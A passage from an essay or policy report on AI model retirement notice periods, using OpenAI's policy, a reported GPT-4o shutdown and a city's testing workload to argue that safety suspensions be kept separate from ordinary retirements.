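Notice periods address the opposite problem, in which a provider withdraws a model too quickly for the people who depend on it. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model from its API and three months for specialised versions, but it may give only two weeks for previews. Suppose the city wants to know whether a replacement would raise its assistant's error rate from 5 to 8 per cent. As with the fraud scores, it would need to check about 1,060 answers from each model. At ten minutes an answer,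 this would take about 350 hours, or more than a month of full-time work for two people. Six months is enough time to do this and to fix problems if the replacement does badly. To finish in two weeks, the city would need about five people working full-time.

OpenAI's promise needs its exception for safety and compliance, because nobody should have to wait six months for a company to stop a dangerous model. But OpenAI decides when the exception applies. On 14 October 2026, it announced that the remaining standard versions of GPT-4o would leave the API on 14 January 2027, giving three months' notice instead of six. Its page gives no reason, and a developer complained on the company's forum that the shutdown came "without required notice". Providers could avoid much of this trouble by treating suspension and retirement differently. They could suspend a model at once for safety, but would have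 to publish the reason, and they would have to give customers the full notice period before retiring a model for any other purpose.
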